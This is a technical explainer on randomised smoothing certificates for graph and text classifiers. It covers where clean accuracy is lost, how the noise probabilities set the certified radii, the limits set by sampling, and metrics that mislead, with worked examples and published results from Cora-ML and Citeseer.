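# The accuracy cost of randomised smoothing for graphs, text and other discrete inputs

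## How smoothing a discrete classifier works and where accuracy is lost

Randomised smoothing makes a classifier provably stable against small, malicious changes to its input. It creates many randomly altered copies of the input, classifies each with an ordinary model, and returns the most common label. A few deliberate changes make little difference among many random ones, so it is possible to prove, for a given input, that no attacker limited to a certain number of changes can alter the returned label.

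The random alterations that make the proof possible also remove information the model needs, so the smoothed model often makes more mistakes than the ordinary one on inputs that nobody has tampered with. Clean accuracy is accuracy on these inputs. The accuracy cost is the ordinary model's clean accuracy without noise, minus the smoothed model's clean accuracy.

### Graphs, text and the attacker

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them. A computer can store it as two tables. The adjacency matrix has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix has a row describing each node. In Cora-ML, a citation network that researchers often use as a test case, the nodes are 2,810 scientific papers, the edges are 7,981 citations, and each paper has 2,879 features that record the words in its abstract. Nearly all the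 entries in both tables are zeros. About 0.1% of the possible edges exist, and fewer than 2% of the feature entries are ones.

A graph neural network labels nodes or whole graphs by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. After a few rounds, a node's label depends on nodes several edges away, so an attacker can change the label without altering the node itself.

A text is a sequence of words from a fixed vocabulary. Replacing a word is a feature perturbation, because it changes the content of only one position. Inserting a word is a structural perturbation, like adding an edge to a graph, because it changes how the parts are arranged.

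A guarantee covers a specific set of altered inputs, called the threat model. Here the attacker alters inputs at test time, after training has finished. For binary data, *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) limits the attacker to at most r_a additions (a 0 becomes a 1) and at most r_d deletions (a 1 becomes a 0). These changes can be anywhere in the graph, including on the neighbours of the node being classified. The certified radius is a pair of limits (r_a, r_d) within which the label provably stays the same.

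### The smoothed classifier

The ordinary model inside the method is the base classifier, f. The noise φ is a rule for altering an input at random, so φ(x) is one altered copy of x. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to such a copy:

g(x) = argmax_y Pr(f(φ(x)) = y)

The top-class probability is the probability of the winning label. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large neural network, so researchers estimate it by running many noisy copies of the input through f and counting the labels. For their graph experiments, Bojchevski and colleagues drew 1,000 copies to pick the winning label and a million to estimate its probability.

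The certificate then uses a cautious lower estimate of that probability and no other information about f. Among all classifiers that give the winning label to the same share of copies of x, it finds the smallest share that any could give that label on copies of an attacked input. If that worst case stays above one half for every input in the threat model, the label cannot change. *EvA* (2025), a paper on attacking graph models, notes that g changes slowly around an input whatever f does, so the reasoning holds for any base classifier. Because the estimate comes from random samples, the guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99%.

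### From Gaussian noise to flips, masks and deletions

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the first tight guarantee of this kind, for images. They added Gaussian noise to every pixel, shifting its brightness by a random amount. Earlier guarantees for the same noise were looser.

Gaussian noise suits pixels but not graphs or text, because adding 0.3 to an entry of the adjacency matrix yields neither an edge nor the absence of one, and adding 0.3 to a word is meaningless. Gaussian noise can still be added to zeros and ones, but *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) shows that this can weaken the certificate. If the classifier rounds each noisy value back to 0 or 1, the result is the same as flipping each entry with a fixed probability (about 16%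 for a noise level of 0.5), and a certificate for the flips is never weaker than the Gaussian one. On purely black-and-white images of handwritten digits, with an attacker who changes three pixels, the flip certificate proved the label correct and stable for 53.9% of test images, against 27.2% with the Gaussian certificate for the same smoothed network. In the same paper, a network trained and smoothed with Gaussian noise reached 46.4%.

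The noise in that work flips zeros and ones with the same probability, which fails on sparse graphs. Bojchevski and colleagues calculate that a flip probability of 1% would add around 28 false edges per node to Cora-ML, where the average node has about 6 real ones. They therefore use separate probabilities for adding an edge (p+, turning a 0 into a 1) and deleting one (p-, turning a 1 into a 0). The noise can then delete real edges often while adding false ones very rarely.

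The standard schemes for text corrupt each token (a word or part of one) independently with a fixed probability, either by replacing it with a random token or by masking it, according to *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026). *CluCERT* (2025) masks some words and fills the gaps with words of similar meaning, and *AdaptDel* (2025) uses random deletion at an adaptable rate. Masking protects especially directly because, if the mask happens to cover every word the attacker replaced, the copy is identical to one made from the original text.

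### Why noise gives both the guarantee and the loss

More noise makes an input and its attacked neighbour harder to tell apart. Suppose an attacker removes one edge from a graph. If the noise flips entries 10% of the time, that edge appears in 90% of the noisy copies of the true graph and 10% of the copies of the attacked one, so the base classifier can react to the difference nearly every time. At a flip probability of 40%, the edge appears in 60% and 40% of the copies, and a single copy is weak evidence of which graph it came from. The attack then loses most of its effect, which makes a guarantee possible.

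Noise can't be applied only to the edges an attacker would change, so it obscures the unaltered edges just as much. In the extreme case, where p+ and p- sum to 1, an entry in the copy is 1 with the same probability whether the original was 0 or 1. All graphs of the same size then produce the same distribution of copies, so the smoothed classifier gives them all the same label, which is perfectly stable but useless. In less extreme cases, smoothing can work because the attacker changes only a few entries, while the evidence for the right label is often spread over many.

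The published figures follow this pattern. When Cohen and colleagues raised the noise level on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 1.0, clean accuracy fell from 67% to 57% to 44%. Using discrete noise on the same images, Lee and colleagues found that lighter noise did better against attackers who change few pixel values, and heavier noise did better against those who change many. In *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023) describe the trade-off as typical of smoothing. Bojchevski and colleagues found an exception on Cora-ML, where clean accuracy rose above that of the ordinary model when the noise altered node features, though it fell when the noise altered edges.

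### Three measures on ten inputs

Suppose there are two labels and a certificate at the radius of interest requires a top-class probability above 0.75. The figures below are invented.

| Input | Ordinary model | Copies with the correct label | Smoothed classifier | Top-class probability | Provably stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 97% | right | 0.97 | yes |
| 2 | right | 93% | right | 0.93 | yes |
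| 3 | right | 90% | right | 0.90 | yes |
| 4 | right | 86% | right | 0.86 | yes |
| 5 | right | 81% | right | 0.81 | yes |
| 6 | right | 68% | right | 0.68 | no |
| 7 | wrong | 58% | right | 0.58 | no |
| 8 | right | 44% | wrong | 0.56 | no |
| 9 | right | 35% | wrong | 0.65 | no |
| 10 | wrong | 12% | wrong | 0.88 | yes |

The ordinary model has a clean accuracy of 80% and the smoothed classifier 70%, so smoothing lowers accuracy by a net 10 percentage points. It introduces errors on two inputs (8 and 9) and corrects one (7). The certified ratio is the share of inputs whose predicted label is provably stable, whether or not it is correct. Here it is 60% (inputs 1 to 5 and input 10). Certified accuracy counts only the inputs whose label is both stable and correct, and is 50%.

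Input 10 shows why the last two measures should be kept apart. Its label is wrong, and the certificate proves that it will stay wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme example of a classifier that assigns the same label, with probability 0.75, to every input. Its certified ratio is 100%, but its accuracy is poor. Readers comparing papers need to know which measure each one uses, because Bojchevski and colleagues report certified ratios for graphs, Cohen and colleagues report certified accuracy for images, and the two figures can differ widely for the same classifier.

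Certified accuracy is also pessimistic, because it is calculated as if the base classifier were the worst possible one. Lee and colleagues checked this on their black-and-white digits by trying every possible attack on one or two pixels. With one pixel changed, true accuracy was 95.4% and certified accuracy was 92.1%. With two, they were 92.6% and 77.4%. A low certified accuracy at a large radius may therefore be due more to a loose certificate than to a vulnerable model.

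### Four sources of the accuracy cost

Measuring accuracy at each stage shows where it is lost. Another invented example has ten inputs and two labels. The ordinary model gets nine right. A model trained on noisy data gets eight right when the inputs have no noise. On noisy copies, it gives the correct label 80% of the time for seven of the inputs and 40% for the other three, an average of 68%. The majority vote then gets the seven right and the three wrong, so accuracy is 70%. Training on noise therefore loses 10 percentage points, classifying noisy copies loses another 12, and the vote recovers 2, for a total loss of 20.

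Smoothing a model trained without noise rarely works well, so the accuracy lost by training with noise is hard to avoid. Cohen and colleagues note that noisy images barely overlap with natural ones, so there is no particular reason for a network trained without noise to label them correctly. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also attributes the poor performance of smoothed classifiers to base classifiers that cannot handle the noise. Bojchevski and colleagues found that training on noisy copies consistently raised the certified ratio of a graph network under feature noise. But fewer rules can fit all the noisy versions of the training data, and *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) attributes part of the loss to this narrowing. Without noise, its model fitted every labelling of the training data that was tested, so a suitable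 rule was available before noise was added.

Even a well-trained network loses accuracy when it classifies noisy copies, because some copies lack evidence that training cannot restore. If a paper has only two citations, a deletion probability of 0.6 removes both from 36% of the copies, and the network must classify those copies using only the remaining information about the paper.

The vote's effect on accuracy is less predictable. In the example, the base classifier mislabelled a fifth of the copies of each of seven inputs, and the vote corrected those errors. The resulting 70% accuracy doesn't show how many copies were mislabelled, although the certificate depends on that share. The other three inputs were labelled correctly on only 40% of copies, so the vote got them wrong. The vote can easily lower overall accuracy instead. If six inputs are right on 45% of copies and four on 95%, the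 average accuracy is 65%, but the vote reduces it to 40%. With three or more labels, the correct label can win with less than half the copies. The clean prediction is then right, but the simple certificate proves nothing because it needs a majority.

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) prove in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that voting shrinks decision regions (the sets of inputs that receive a given label), so some classes lose more accuracy than others. They also show that training on noisy data does not necessarily fix this, because the training objective and the vote conflict. When the average accuracy loss is 2 points, one class could therefore lose much more.

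The last source of lost accuracy is abstention. When the two leading labels are too close to separate on the copies drawn, a careful implementation returns no label, and the input does not count as correct. In the running example, this would not lower accuracy if the abstentions fell on the three inputs that were already wrong. In other cases it can, but abstention is the only source of loss that more computation directly reduces. On ImageNet at the lowest noise level, the classifier of Cohen and colleagues abstained on 12% of inputs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. They also warn that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may be able to push the vote close enough to a tie to force frequent abstentions, even though the smoothed classifier's label has not changed. Extra copies do not fully remove this weakness.

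## What the noise probabilities buy in certified radius

For each attack size, a label counts as provably stable only if the top-class probability exceeds a threshold. The noise probabilities p+ and p- alone set this threshold, while the model, data and training determine whether a particular input's top-class probability exceeds it. Heavier noise generally lowers the threshold, but it also makes the base classifier less consistent, which lowers the top-class probability. The certified radius therefore grows only if the threshold falls faster than that probability.

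### The worst-case classifier

Bojchevski and colleagues treat the input x as a list of zeros and ones. For a graph, this is the adjacency or feature matrix written out in a row. The noise flips each entry independently, and the attacked input x' differs from x by r_a additions and r_d deletions. Attacks that make fewer changes than the budget allows need no separate check, because the worst case always uses the full budget.

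Let p be the top-class probability, the share of noisy copies of x to which the base classifier f gives the winning label y. The worst case over all classifiers h with the same p is then:

ρ(p) = min Pr(h(φ(x')) = y), over all h with Pr(h(φ(x)) = y) = p

Since f is one of the candidates, its share on x' is at least ρ(p). If ρ(p) is above 0.5, the label stays the same on x'.

Any h must give the label y to a share p of the copies of x, and the worst h gives it to copies that x produces often and x' produces rarely. This h can be built by ranking all possible copies by their likelihood ratio (the probability of getting that copy from x, divided by the probability of getting it from x') and labelling them y from the top down until their probabilities under x add up to p. Lee and colleagues proved that this greedy rule gives the exact minimum. It is a version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard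 result about telling two statistical hypotheses apart.

The bound depends on f only through p. The same is true for the smoothed models in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025), which return a set of possible labels instead of one. Lee and colleagues measured how pessimistic this makes the bound for decision trees that predict a biochemical property of molecules, which are simple enough to compute the true worst case for. The true worst-case probability differed from the general bound by 0.358 on average when one feature changed, and by 0.402 when two changed.

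### Sorting the copies into a few groups

A list of d entries has 2^d possible noisy copies, far too many to rank one by one. But most entries cancel out of the ratio, because the noise behaves identically where x and x' agree and so contributes the same factor to both probabilities. Only the r_a + r_d entries where x and x' differ affect the ratio.

Among these, only the number q that differ from x in the noisy copy matters. Take an entry that the attacker added. If the copy agrees with x there, the entry contributes (1 - p+)/p- to the ratio, and if it differs, p+/(1 - p-). For an entry that the attacker deleted, the two values are (1 - p-)/p+ and p-/(1 - p+). In both cases, going from "agrees" to "differs" multiplies the ratio by the same number, p+ p- / ((1 - p+)(1 - p-)). All copies with the same q therefore have the same ratio:

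η_q = [p+/(1 - p-)]^(q - r_d) × [p-/(1 - p+)]^(q - r_a)

Since q runs from 0 to r_a + r_d, there are r_a + r_d + 1 groups. If p+ and p- sum to less than 1, the ratio falls as q rises, so the groups are already in the order needed to construct the worst-case classifier, starting from q = 0.

The remaining step is to compute the probability of each group. For copies of x, q is the number of disputed entries that the noise flips. Each of the r_a additions flips with probability p+, and each of the r_d deletions flips with probability p-. So q follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in independent trials with unequal chances and can be computed with a short recursion. For copies of x', a disputed entry differs from x when the noise leaves the attacker's change in place, so the chances become 1 - p- for the additions and 1 - p+ for the deletions.

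Here is the whole calculation for an attacker who adds one entry and deletes another, with p+ = 0.01 and p- = 0.6:

| Disputed entries that differ from x (q) | Share of copies of x | Share of copies of x' | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.396 | 0.006 | 66 |
| 1 | 0.598 | 0.598 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.396 | 0.015 |

When p = 0.95, the worst-case classifier assigns y to the whole first group, which has probability 0.396 under x, and to enough of the group with q = 1 to make up the remaining 0.554. The probability of y on x' is then 0.006 + 0.554 = 0.56, which is above 0.5, so the label is certified. At p = 0.85 the same sum gives 0.46 and the certificate fails. The certificate holds only when p is above 0.89.

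It is often quicker to start from the errors. The worst-case classifier misclassifies a share 1 - p of the copies of x, and these errors fall first in the group with the lowest ratio, where each one adds the most error on x'. In the table, a given share of errors in the bottom group is 66 times as large on x' as on x.

The test against 0.5 is exact only when there are two labels. When there are more, Bojchevski and colleagues also compute an upper bound on the runner-up's share and check that y's share stays above it, which can certify inputs whose winning label has less than half the votes. On the features of Cora-ML, this multi-class version raised the certified ratio by 0.012 on average. At large radii the test against 0.5 did better, because estimating several shares with the same overall confidence loosens the bound on each one.

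### Why the size of the input drops out

These formulas do not depend on the input length d, so two inputs with the same estimated shares have the same certified radius, whether they have a hundred entries or eight million. A program therefore needs to compute the radius only once for each distinct result of the vote.

Lee and colleagues grouped the copies by counting changes over the whole input, which gives up to (d + 1)^2 groups. An adjacency matrix for n nodes has n^2 entries, so the number of groups can grow as n^4. On ImageNet, their calculation took about four days for each noise level and radius, though it did not have to be repeated for new images. Bojchevski and colleagues report computing the same certificate in 2.5 milliseconds, with the same certified accuracy at every radius they compared.

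The thresholds don't depend on the size of the graph, but the number of false edges per node does. The addition probability of 0.01 that creates about 28 false edges per node on Cora-ML would create about 197 on PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 papers. A base classifier would be much less likely to reach the same threshold on PubMed, so a value of p+ that works on one graph may not work on a larger one.

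The grouping also works when an attacker changes both edges and features. The noise can use separate probabilities for the adjacency and feature matrices. Each group is then defined by two counts, the number of differences among the edges and the number among the features. A group's probability is the product of the edge and feature probabilities, and its likelihood ratio is the product of the two ratios. Even with four separate radii (additions and deletions for each matrix), the number of groups stays manageable because each radius is typically below 100. On Cora-ML, Bojchevski and colleagues found that the combined certificates were slightly weaker than those for one matrix at a time.

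### Equal probabilities and a single flip

The scheme of Lee and colleagues is the special case in which p+ and p- both equal s. Additions and deletions then count equally, so only the total number of flips matters.

With one flip there are two groups. The disputed entry keeps its original value in a share 1 - s of the copies of x, but has that value in only a share s of the copies of x'. In the other group the shares are reversed. The worst-case classifier puts all its errors in this second group, where each one counts (1 - s)/s times on x'. The label is safe as long as (1 - p)(1 - s)/s is below 0.5, which rearranges to:

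p > 1 - s / (2(1 - s))

The top-class probability must exceed about 0.995 at a flip probability of 0.01, about 0.944 at 0.1, and about 0.667 at 0.4. With light noise, the base classifier may err on only about half as many copies as have any given entry flipped. At 1% noise, the entry is in its attacked state in 1% of the copies of x but 99% of the copies of x', so a classifier that failed on half of that 1% would fail on nearly half the copies of x'.

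For attacks of a few flips, certifying each further flip multiplies the base classifier's tolerable error rate on noisy copies by s/(1 - s). At s = 0.1 this factor is one ninth, so the thresholds are 0.994 for two flips and 0.9993 for three.

The number of noisy copies sampled also limits the certified radius. If all of a million copies get the same label, the one-sided 99% lower bound on the top-class probability is about 0.999995. That is enough to certify five flips at s = 0.1 and two at s = 0.01. Certifying a third flip at s = 0.01 would take roughly nine million unanimous copies. With 1,000 copies, a unanimous vote gives a bound of 0.9954, which barely certifies one flip at s = 0.01. A published radius of zero can therefore result from too few samples as well as from a fragile model.

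### Noise that only deletes

Setting p+ to 0 removes the false edges or features altogether and leaves formulas short enough to work out by hand. The noisy copies now fall into three sets. Both x and x' can produce a copy in which every disputed entry is 0. From x this requires the noise to delete all r_d entries that the attacker would delete, which has probability (p-)^r_d. From x' it requires the noise to delete all r_a of the attacker's additions, which has probability (p-)^r_a. Copies that keep at least one of the r_d entries can come only from x, with total probability 1 - (p-)^r_d. Copies that keep at least one of the attacker's additions can come only from x'. (The appendix of Bojchevski and colleagues prints the exponent r_a for the shared copies under both inputs. Under x it has to be r_d, or the probabilities would not sum to 1.)

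The worst-case classifier first gives y to the copies that only x can produce, since these cost nothing on x'. It spends the rest of p on the shared copies, and gives y to none of those that only x' can produce. The result is:

ρ(p) = (p-)^r_a × (1 - (1 - p)/(p-)^r_d)

(If p is too small to reach the shared copies, ρ is 0.) For an attacker who only deletes, r_a is 0 and the condition ρ > 0.5 becomes:

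(p-)^r_d > 2(1 - p)

For an attacker who only adds, r_d is 0 and the condition becomes:

p × (p-)^r_a > 0.5

With p- = 0.8 and a top-class probability of 0.99, the deletion condition holds for up to 17 deletions, because 0.8^17 is 0.0225 and the right-hand side is 0.02. The addition condition holds for only up to 3 additions, because 0.8^3 is 0.512 and 0.8^4 is 0.41. Under mixed attacks, the same input is safe against 16 deletions with one addition, 13 deletions with two additions, or 3 deletions with three additions.

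Higher confidence helps with deletions but hardly at all with additions. At p = 0.999 the number of certified deletions rises from 17 to 27, while the number of additions stays at 3, and even p = 1 doesn't increase it. When an attacker adds four edges, at least one of them survives in 59% of the copies of x'. No copy of the clean graph contains such an edge, so even if f classifies every clean copy correctly, the certificate has to assume that it misclassifies all of these. The multi-class version has the same limit on additions, which only a higher deletion probability raises. No addition is certifiable at p- = 0.5 or below, and at p- = 0.9 the limit is 6.

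Deletions are different because every copy of the attacked graph is also a possible copy of the clean one. Any failures of f on those copies already count in the vote on the clean graph, although they become rare there as r_d grows.

A certificate for edge deletions can also protect against fake edges if it starts from the graph the defender receives, which an attacker may already have altered. This matters because adding edges is often easier for an attacker than removing them. The defender needs to know whether the unseen clean graph would get the same label as the received one. Getting back to the clean graph means deleting the edges the attacker added and restoring those the attacker deleted. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) states the rule formally: r_a and r_d swap when the certificate starts from the altered input. A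 certificate for 17 deletions on a received graph therefore covers up to 17 edges that an attacker may have inserted. Bojchevski and colleagues give this as a reason to certify deletions in particular. The vote must still reach the threshold on the received graph, and a figure measured on clean test graphs does not show how often it will do so after an attack.

### What the reported radii show

Bojchevski and colleagues measured the certified radii that these noise probabilities give in practice. They applied noise to the node features of Cora-ML, used a graph convolutional network (a common type of graph neural network) as the base classifier, and averaged each node's largest certified radius over all nodes. The last two columns of the table below give their results. The three columns before them give the top-class probability that the formulas above require, for an attacker who only adds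 or only deletes.

| p+ | p- | Needed for 10 deletions | Needed for 3 additions | Needed for 5 additions | Mean r_d | Mean r_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | over 0.99999999 | 0.9993 | 0.99999 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.9995 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.941 | 0.948 | 0.971 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.946 | 0.977 | impossible | 18.66 | 2.14 |

The thresholds in the table assume the simple test against 0.5, but the reported means come from the multi-class version, so the two correspond only roughly.

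Setting p+ and p- equal gives poor certificates. The highest shared value that kept clean accuracy reasonable was 0.1, and with it the certificate covers two changes on average. A masking scheme that kept a fifth of the entries reached 2.01. For small numbers of deletions, each deletion multiplies the tolerable share of errors by p-/(1 - p+), which is 0.11 in the top row, 0.61 in the second and 0.81 in the third. A high p- therefore makes deletions easier to certify.

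A high p- is useful only if the base classifier can still classify the noisy copies, and sparsity helps it do so. A Cora-ML paper has about 51 of the 2,879 possible words. Setting both probabilities to 0.1 keeps about 46 of them but adds about 283 false ones. With p+ = 0.01 and p- = 0.6, only about 20 real words remain, but there are only about 28 false ones, so the share of real words in the copy rises from about 14% to 42%.

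Raising p- from 0.6 to 0.8 increases both radii. The radius for additions grows because the noise removes the attacker's additions more often, which lowers the threshold for three additions from 0.990 to 0.948.

Lowering p+ from 0.01 to 0 raised the mean deletion radius by almost half, from 12.65 to 18.66. The top-class probability needed to certify ten deletions rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.946, which alone would have shrunk the radius a little, so the gain has to come from higher top-class probabilities. With p- = 0.8, about 10 real words survive in each copy, and removing the 28 false words around them evidently made the base classifier much more consistent. As a rough conversion, the 12.65 deletions in the third row correspond to a top-class probability of about 0.966, and the 18.66 in the last row to about 0.992. The mean addition radius fell from 4.94 to 2.14, as it had to, because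 p+ = 0 caps it at 3 for every node.

The same thing happened on black-and-white images of digits. Bojchevski and colleagues lowered p+ from 0.2 to 0.1 and kept p- at 0.2. This made the threshold for one deletion slightly stricter (0.889 instead of 0.875), but the certified ratio for deletions rose significantly, and the ratio for additions stayed about the same. A small p+ therefore makes the attacker's additions harder to tell from noise, since false entries also appear in copies of the clean input, but it also disturbs the base classifier. The disturbance is large on sparse data because it has many zeros to flip.

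### Why more noise can certify fewer inputs

A larger mean radius can come with fewer certified inputs. In tests on Cora-ML features, Bojchevski and colleagues found that higher flip probabilities extended the largest radii but reduced the share of nodes certified at small radii, even though clean accuracy varied by at most 2% across the settings.

This follows from the thresholds. At radius zero the threshold of the simple test is 0.5 whatever the noise, so heavier noise cannot help there and can push some inputs below it. At a radius of one, the threshold drops a little, from 0.697 to 0.596, when p- rises from 0.6 to 0.8 with p+ at 0.01. At a radius of ten deletions, the same change in p- raises the tolerable share of errors nearly eighteenfold, from 0.3% to 5.9%. Inputs with a strong majority can therefore be certified at larger radii, while inputs with a weak majority were never close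 to a large radius and may lose the small one they had.

In an invented example with two nodes, raising p- from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the top-class probability from 0.99 to 0.97 for node A and from 0.75 to 0.58 for node B.

| Node | Certified deletions at p- = 0.6 | Certified deletions at p- = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 13 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 4 | 6.5 |

With the heavier noise, the mean radius rises by more than half, but the certified ratio at one deletion drops from 100% to 50%. The lighter noise is better for someone who expects attackers to change one or two entries, although its mean radius is lower. Lee and colleagues published their ImageNet results radius by radius for each noise level, so readers can make that choice, which they couldn't do from a mean radius alone.

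## How to measure the accuracy cost

Whether lighter or heavier noise is better depends on how many changes an attacker can make, so a measurement should start by fixing that limit. The limit should be plausible for the data, specify whether the changes are to edges, features or words, and count additions and deletions separately. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that an attacker who may change 5% of the edges in Cora-ML can make 798 changes, while the average node has fewer than six edges.

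### From the budget to a result

The next step is to train an ordinary model without noise, tune it properly and record its clean accuracy. A badly tuned reference understates the accuracy lost to smoothing. When the attacker changes edges, a second reference model that uses only the node features is also useful. Edge changes can't affect this model, so its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy at every edge radius. If a smoothed graph network has lower certified accuracy than this model at the chosen budget, ignoring the graph would give better protection.

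The next step is to sweep the noise probabilities and compare the settings on validation data rather than test data. Bojchevski and colleagues recommend the highest flip probabilities at which the smoothed classifier stays about as accurate as the ordinary model. A more direct rule for a fixed budget is to choose, among the settings with acceptable clean accuracy, the one with the highest certified accuracy at that budget. Heavier noise can certify fewer inputs at small radii, so the two rules may lead to different settings.

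Each noise setting needs its own base classifier, trained on inputs with the same noise. Otherwise the sweep favours the setting closest to the training noise. Retraining need not take much compute. When Bojchevski and colleagues tried averaging over up to 100 noisy copies per training step on Cora-ML, a single copy gave the best certificates.

Evaluating a trained model takes two separate sets of noisy copies of each input, one to pick the winning label and one to estimate its probability. If the same set were used for both, a label that won by chance would also tend to get too high an estimate. Measuring clean accuracy takes fewer copies than computing a certificate. Bojchevski and colleagues used 10,000 for clean accuracy and a million for certificates. Abstentions count as errors.

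The last step is to repeat the whole procedure over several random splits into training, validation and test data. It is best to calculate the accuracy cost on each split before averaging, because some splits are harder for both models. The report should give the clean accuracy of both models, the certified accuracy at the budget, the number of copies, the confidence level and the spread across splits.

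Gosch and colleagues' results for Citeseer, another citation network, show why the reference model matters. All three smoothed classifiers below use the same edge noise (p+ = 0.01, p- = 0.6), and the figures are percentages of test nodes.

| Base classifier | Accuracy without noise | Smoothed, no attack | Certified for 3 additions | Certified for 5 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, regular training | 72.0 | 38.3 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
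| GPRGNN, regular training | 74.2 | 56.2 | 44.1 | 46.1 |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 73.7 | 72.3 | 69.1 | 69.8 |

GCN is the graph convolutional network from the last section. GPRGNN learns how much weight to give neighbours at each distance. Adversarial training means training on graphs altered by a new attack at each step. In the "no attack" column, a node counts only if its predicted label is right and the samples confirm that this label has a majority.

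The accuracy cost falls from 33.7 points in the top row to 18.0 and then 1.4 in the bottom row, with the same noise in every row. The 1.4 is measured against the same network without noise, and the cost becomes 1.9 points against the regularly trained GPRGNN and -0.3 against the GCN. The best ordinary model available is the right comparison for deciding whether to use smoothing at all. The results also vary a lot between splits. The GCN's 38.3% has a standard error of 11.5 points over three splits.

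### The limit set by sampling

The certificate usually uses the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound as its lower estimate of the top-class probability. Suppose k of N copies get the winning label, and α is the accepted risk that the bound is too high. The bound p_L is the top-class probability at which the chance of k or more copies getting that label is exactly α. At any lower probability, a count that high would be even less likely.

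When all N copies agree, the calculation is short. The chance of a unanimous vote is p_L^N, and setting this equal to α gives:

p_L = α^(1/N)

With α = 0.01, this formula gives the unanimous-vote bounds from the last section, 0.9954 for 1,000 copies and 0.999995 for 1,000,000. At p- = 0.8, the deletion-only condition is 0.8^r_d > 2(1 - p_L), so these bounds limit the certified deletions to 21 and 51 respectively, even if the model classifies every copy the same way. Each tenfold increase in copies raises the limit by about ten deletions at p- = 0.8, but only four or five at p- = 0.6.

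A few dissenting votes also lower the radius sharply when the sample is small. With 1,000 copies, one dissenting vote lowers the radius from 21 to 19, and five lower it to 16. With a million copies and the same 99.5% agreement as in the five-vote case, the radius is 20.

For the multi-class certificate, Bojchevski and colleagues divide the accepted risk α equally among the C labels, using α/C for each. With seven labels, this lowers one cap from 21 to 19 and the other from 51 to 50.

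The risk α applies to each input separately, so at α = 0.01 a test on 1,000 nodes will produce, on average, up to ten bounds that are too high. Results with different values of α or N are not directly comparable, especially at large radii. If certified accuracy drops suddenly to zero at the largest radius that a unanimous vote can certify, the cause is the sample size, and more copies may extend the curve.

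### Figures that mislead

Heavy noise can push a smoothed classifier towards giving every input the same label, which makes its certified ratio perfect. Mohapatra and colleagues show that as Gaussian noise increases, a narrow class eventually loses its decision region. The certified radius of inputs in that class first rises and then falls to zero.

Such a collapse is easy to spot if a report gives clean accuracy beside certified accuracy at several radii. The figures will be almost the same at every radius below the sampling cap, and close to the share of test inputs that belong to one class. Counting how often the classifier returns each label will confirm the collapse or rule it out.

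Relative gains look enormous when the baseline has collapsed. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method raised clean accuracy on Cora-ML by 437.1% over ordinary smoothing, at a setting meant to withstand 20 inserted edges. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the baseline must have been below 19%. On Citeseer, the baseline's clean and certified accuracy were both 14.7%, which suggests it had collapsed. Readers can't work out the accuracy cost from such gains unless the paper also gives the accuracy of an ordinary model.

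An average radius can be high even when the labels are wrong. The mean deletion radius of 18.66 from the last section covers all nodes, whether or not their labels are right. A classifier that always returned one label would have had a mean radius of about 50 at the same noise and with the same million copies.

Leaving out the wrong labels does not fully fix the average radius. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius, and that the average is extremely sensitive to improvements on easy inputs. In the deletion-only example from the last section, raising a node's top-class probability from 0.99 to 0.999 added ten deletions to its radius, but correcting a mislabelled node by raising the right label's probability from 0.45 to 0.65 would add only one.

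Sun and colleagues also found that existing training methods for images raised the average radius but consistently made models less robust on hard inputs. They matched those gains in average radius, and set a new record on the CIFAR-10 image collection, with tricks such as discarding hard training examples. They suggest publishing the distribution of the base classifier's accuracy on noisy copies of each input, so that readers can work out the share of inputs above any threshold.

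Radii are also measured in different units. Replacing a word in a text may count as one change, but replacing a word in a Cora-ML paper's feature list takes one deletion and one addition. Units may differ even between two edge certificates. Bojchevski and colleagues note that their radius counts undirected edges while an older certificate counts directed ones, so in the comparison their radius is effectively twice as large as plotted.

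A radius is easier to judge when compared with the size of the input. According to Gosch and colleagues, most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three edges, so a certificate for three deletions means that most nodes would keep their predicted label even if they lost all their edges. Three replaced words are a much smaller share of a long review. Cullen and colleagues point out that a radius of 2 is hard to interpret without knowing whether other clean inputs lie within that distance.

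### Evaluating on nodes the model has already seen

Tests of node classifiers have an extra problem because the training and test nodes often belong to the same graph. In transductive evaluation, the model trains on the whole clean graph, including the test nodes and their edges but not the test labels. In inductive evaluation, the researcher removes the validation and test nodes before training and adds them back only for evaluation.

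Gosch and colleagues prove that a transductive model can be perfectly robust without learning anything about robustness. Any graph network can be modified to store the clean graph and run on that instead of the input it receives, so attacks have no effect and clean accuracy is unchanged. If this model were the base classifier for smoothing, every noisy copy would get the same labels as the clean graph. The accuracy cost would be zero at any noise level, and every node's radius would reach the sampling cap.

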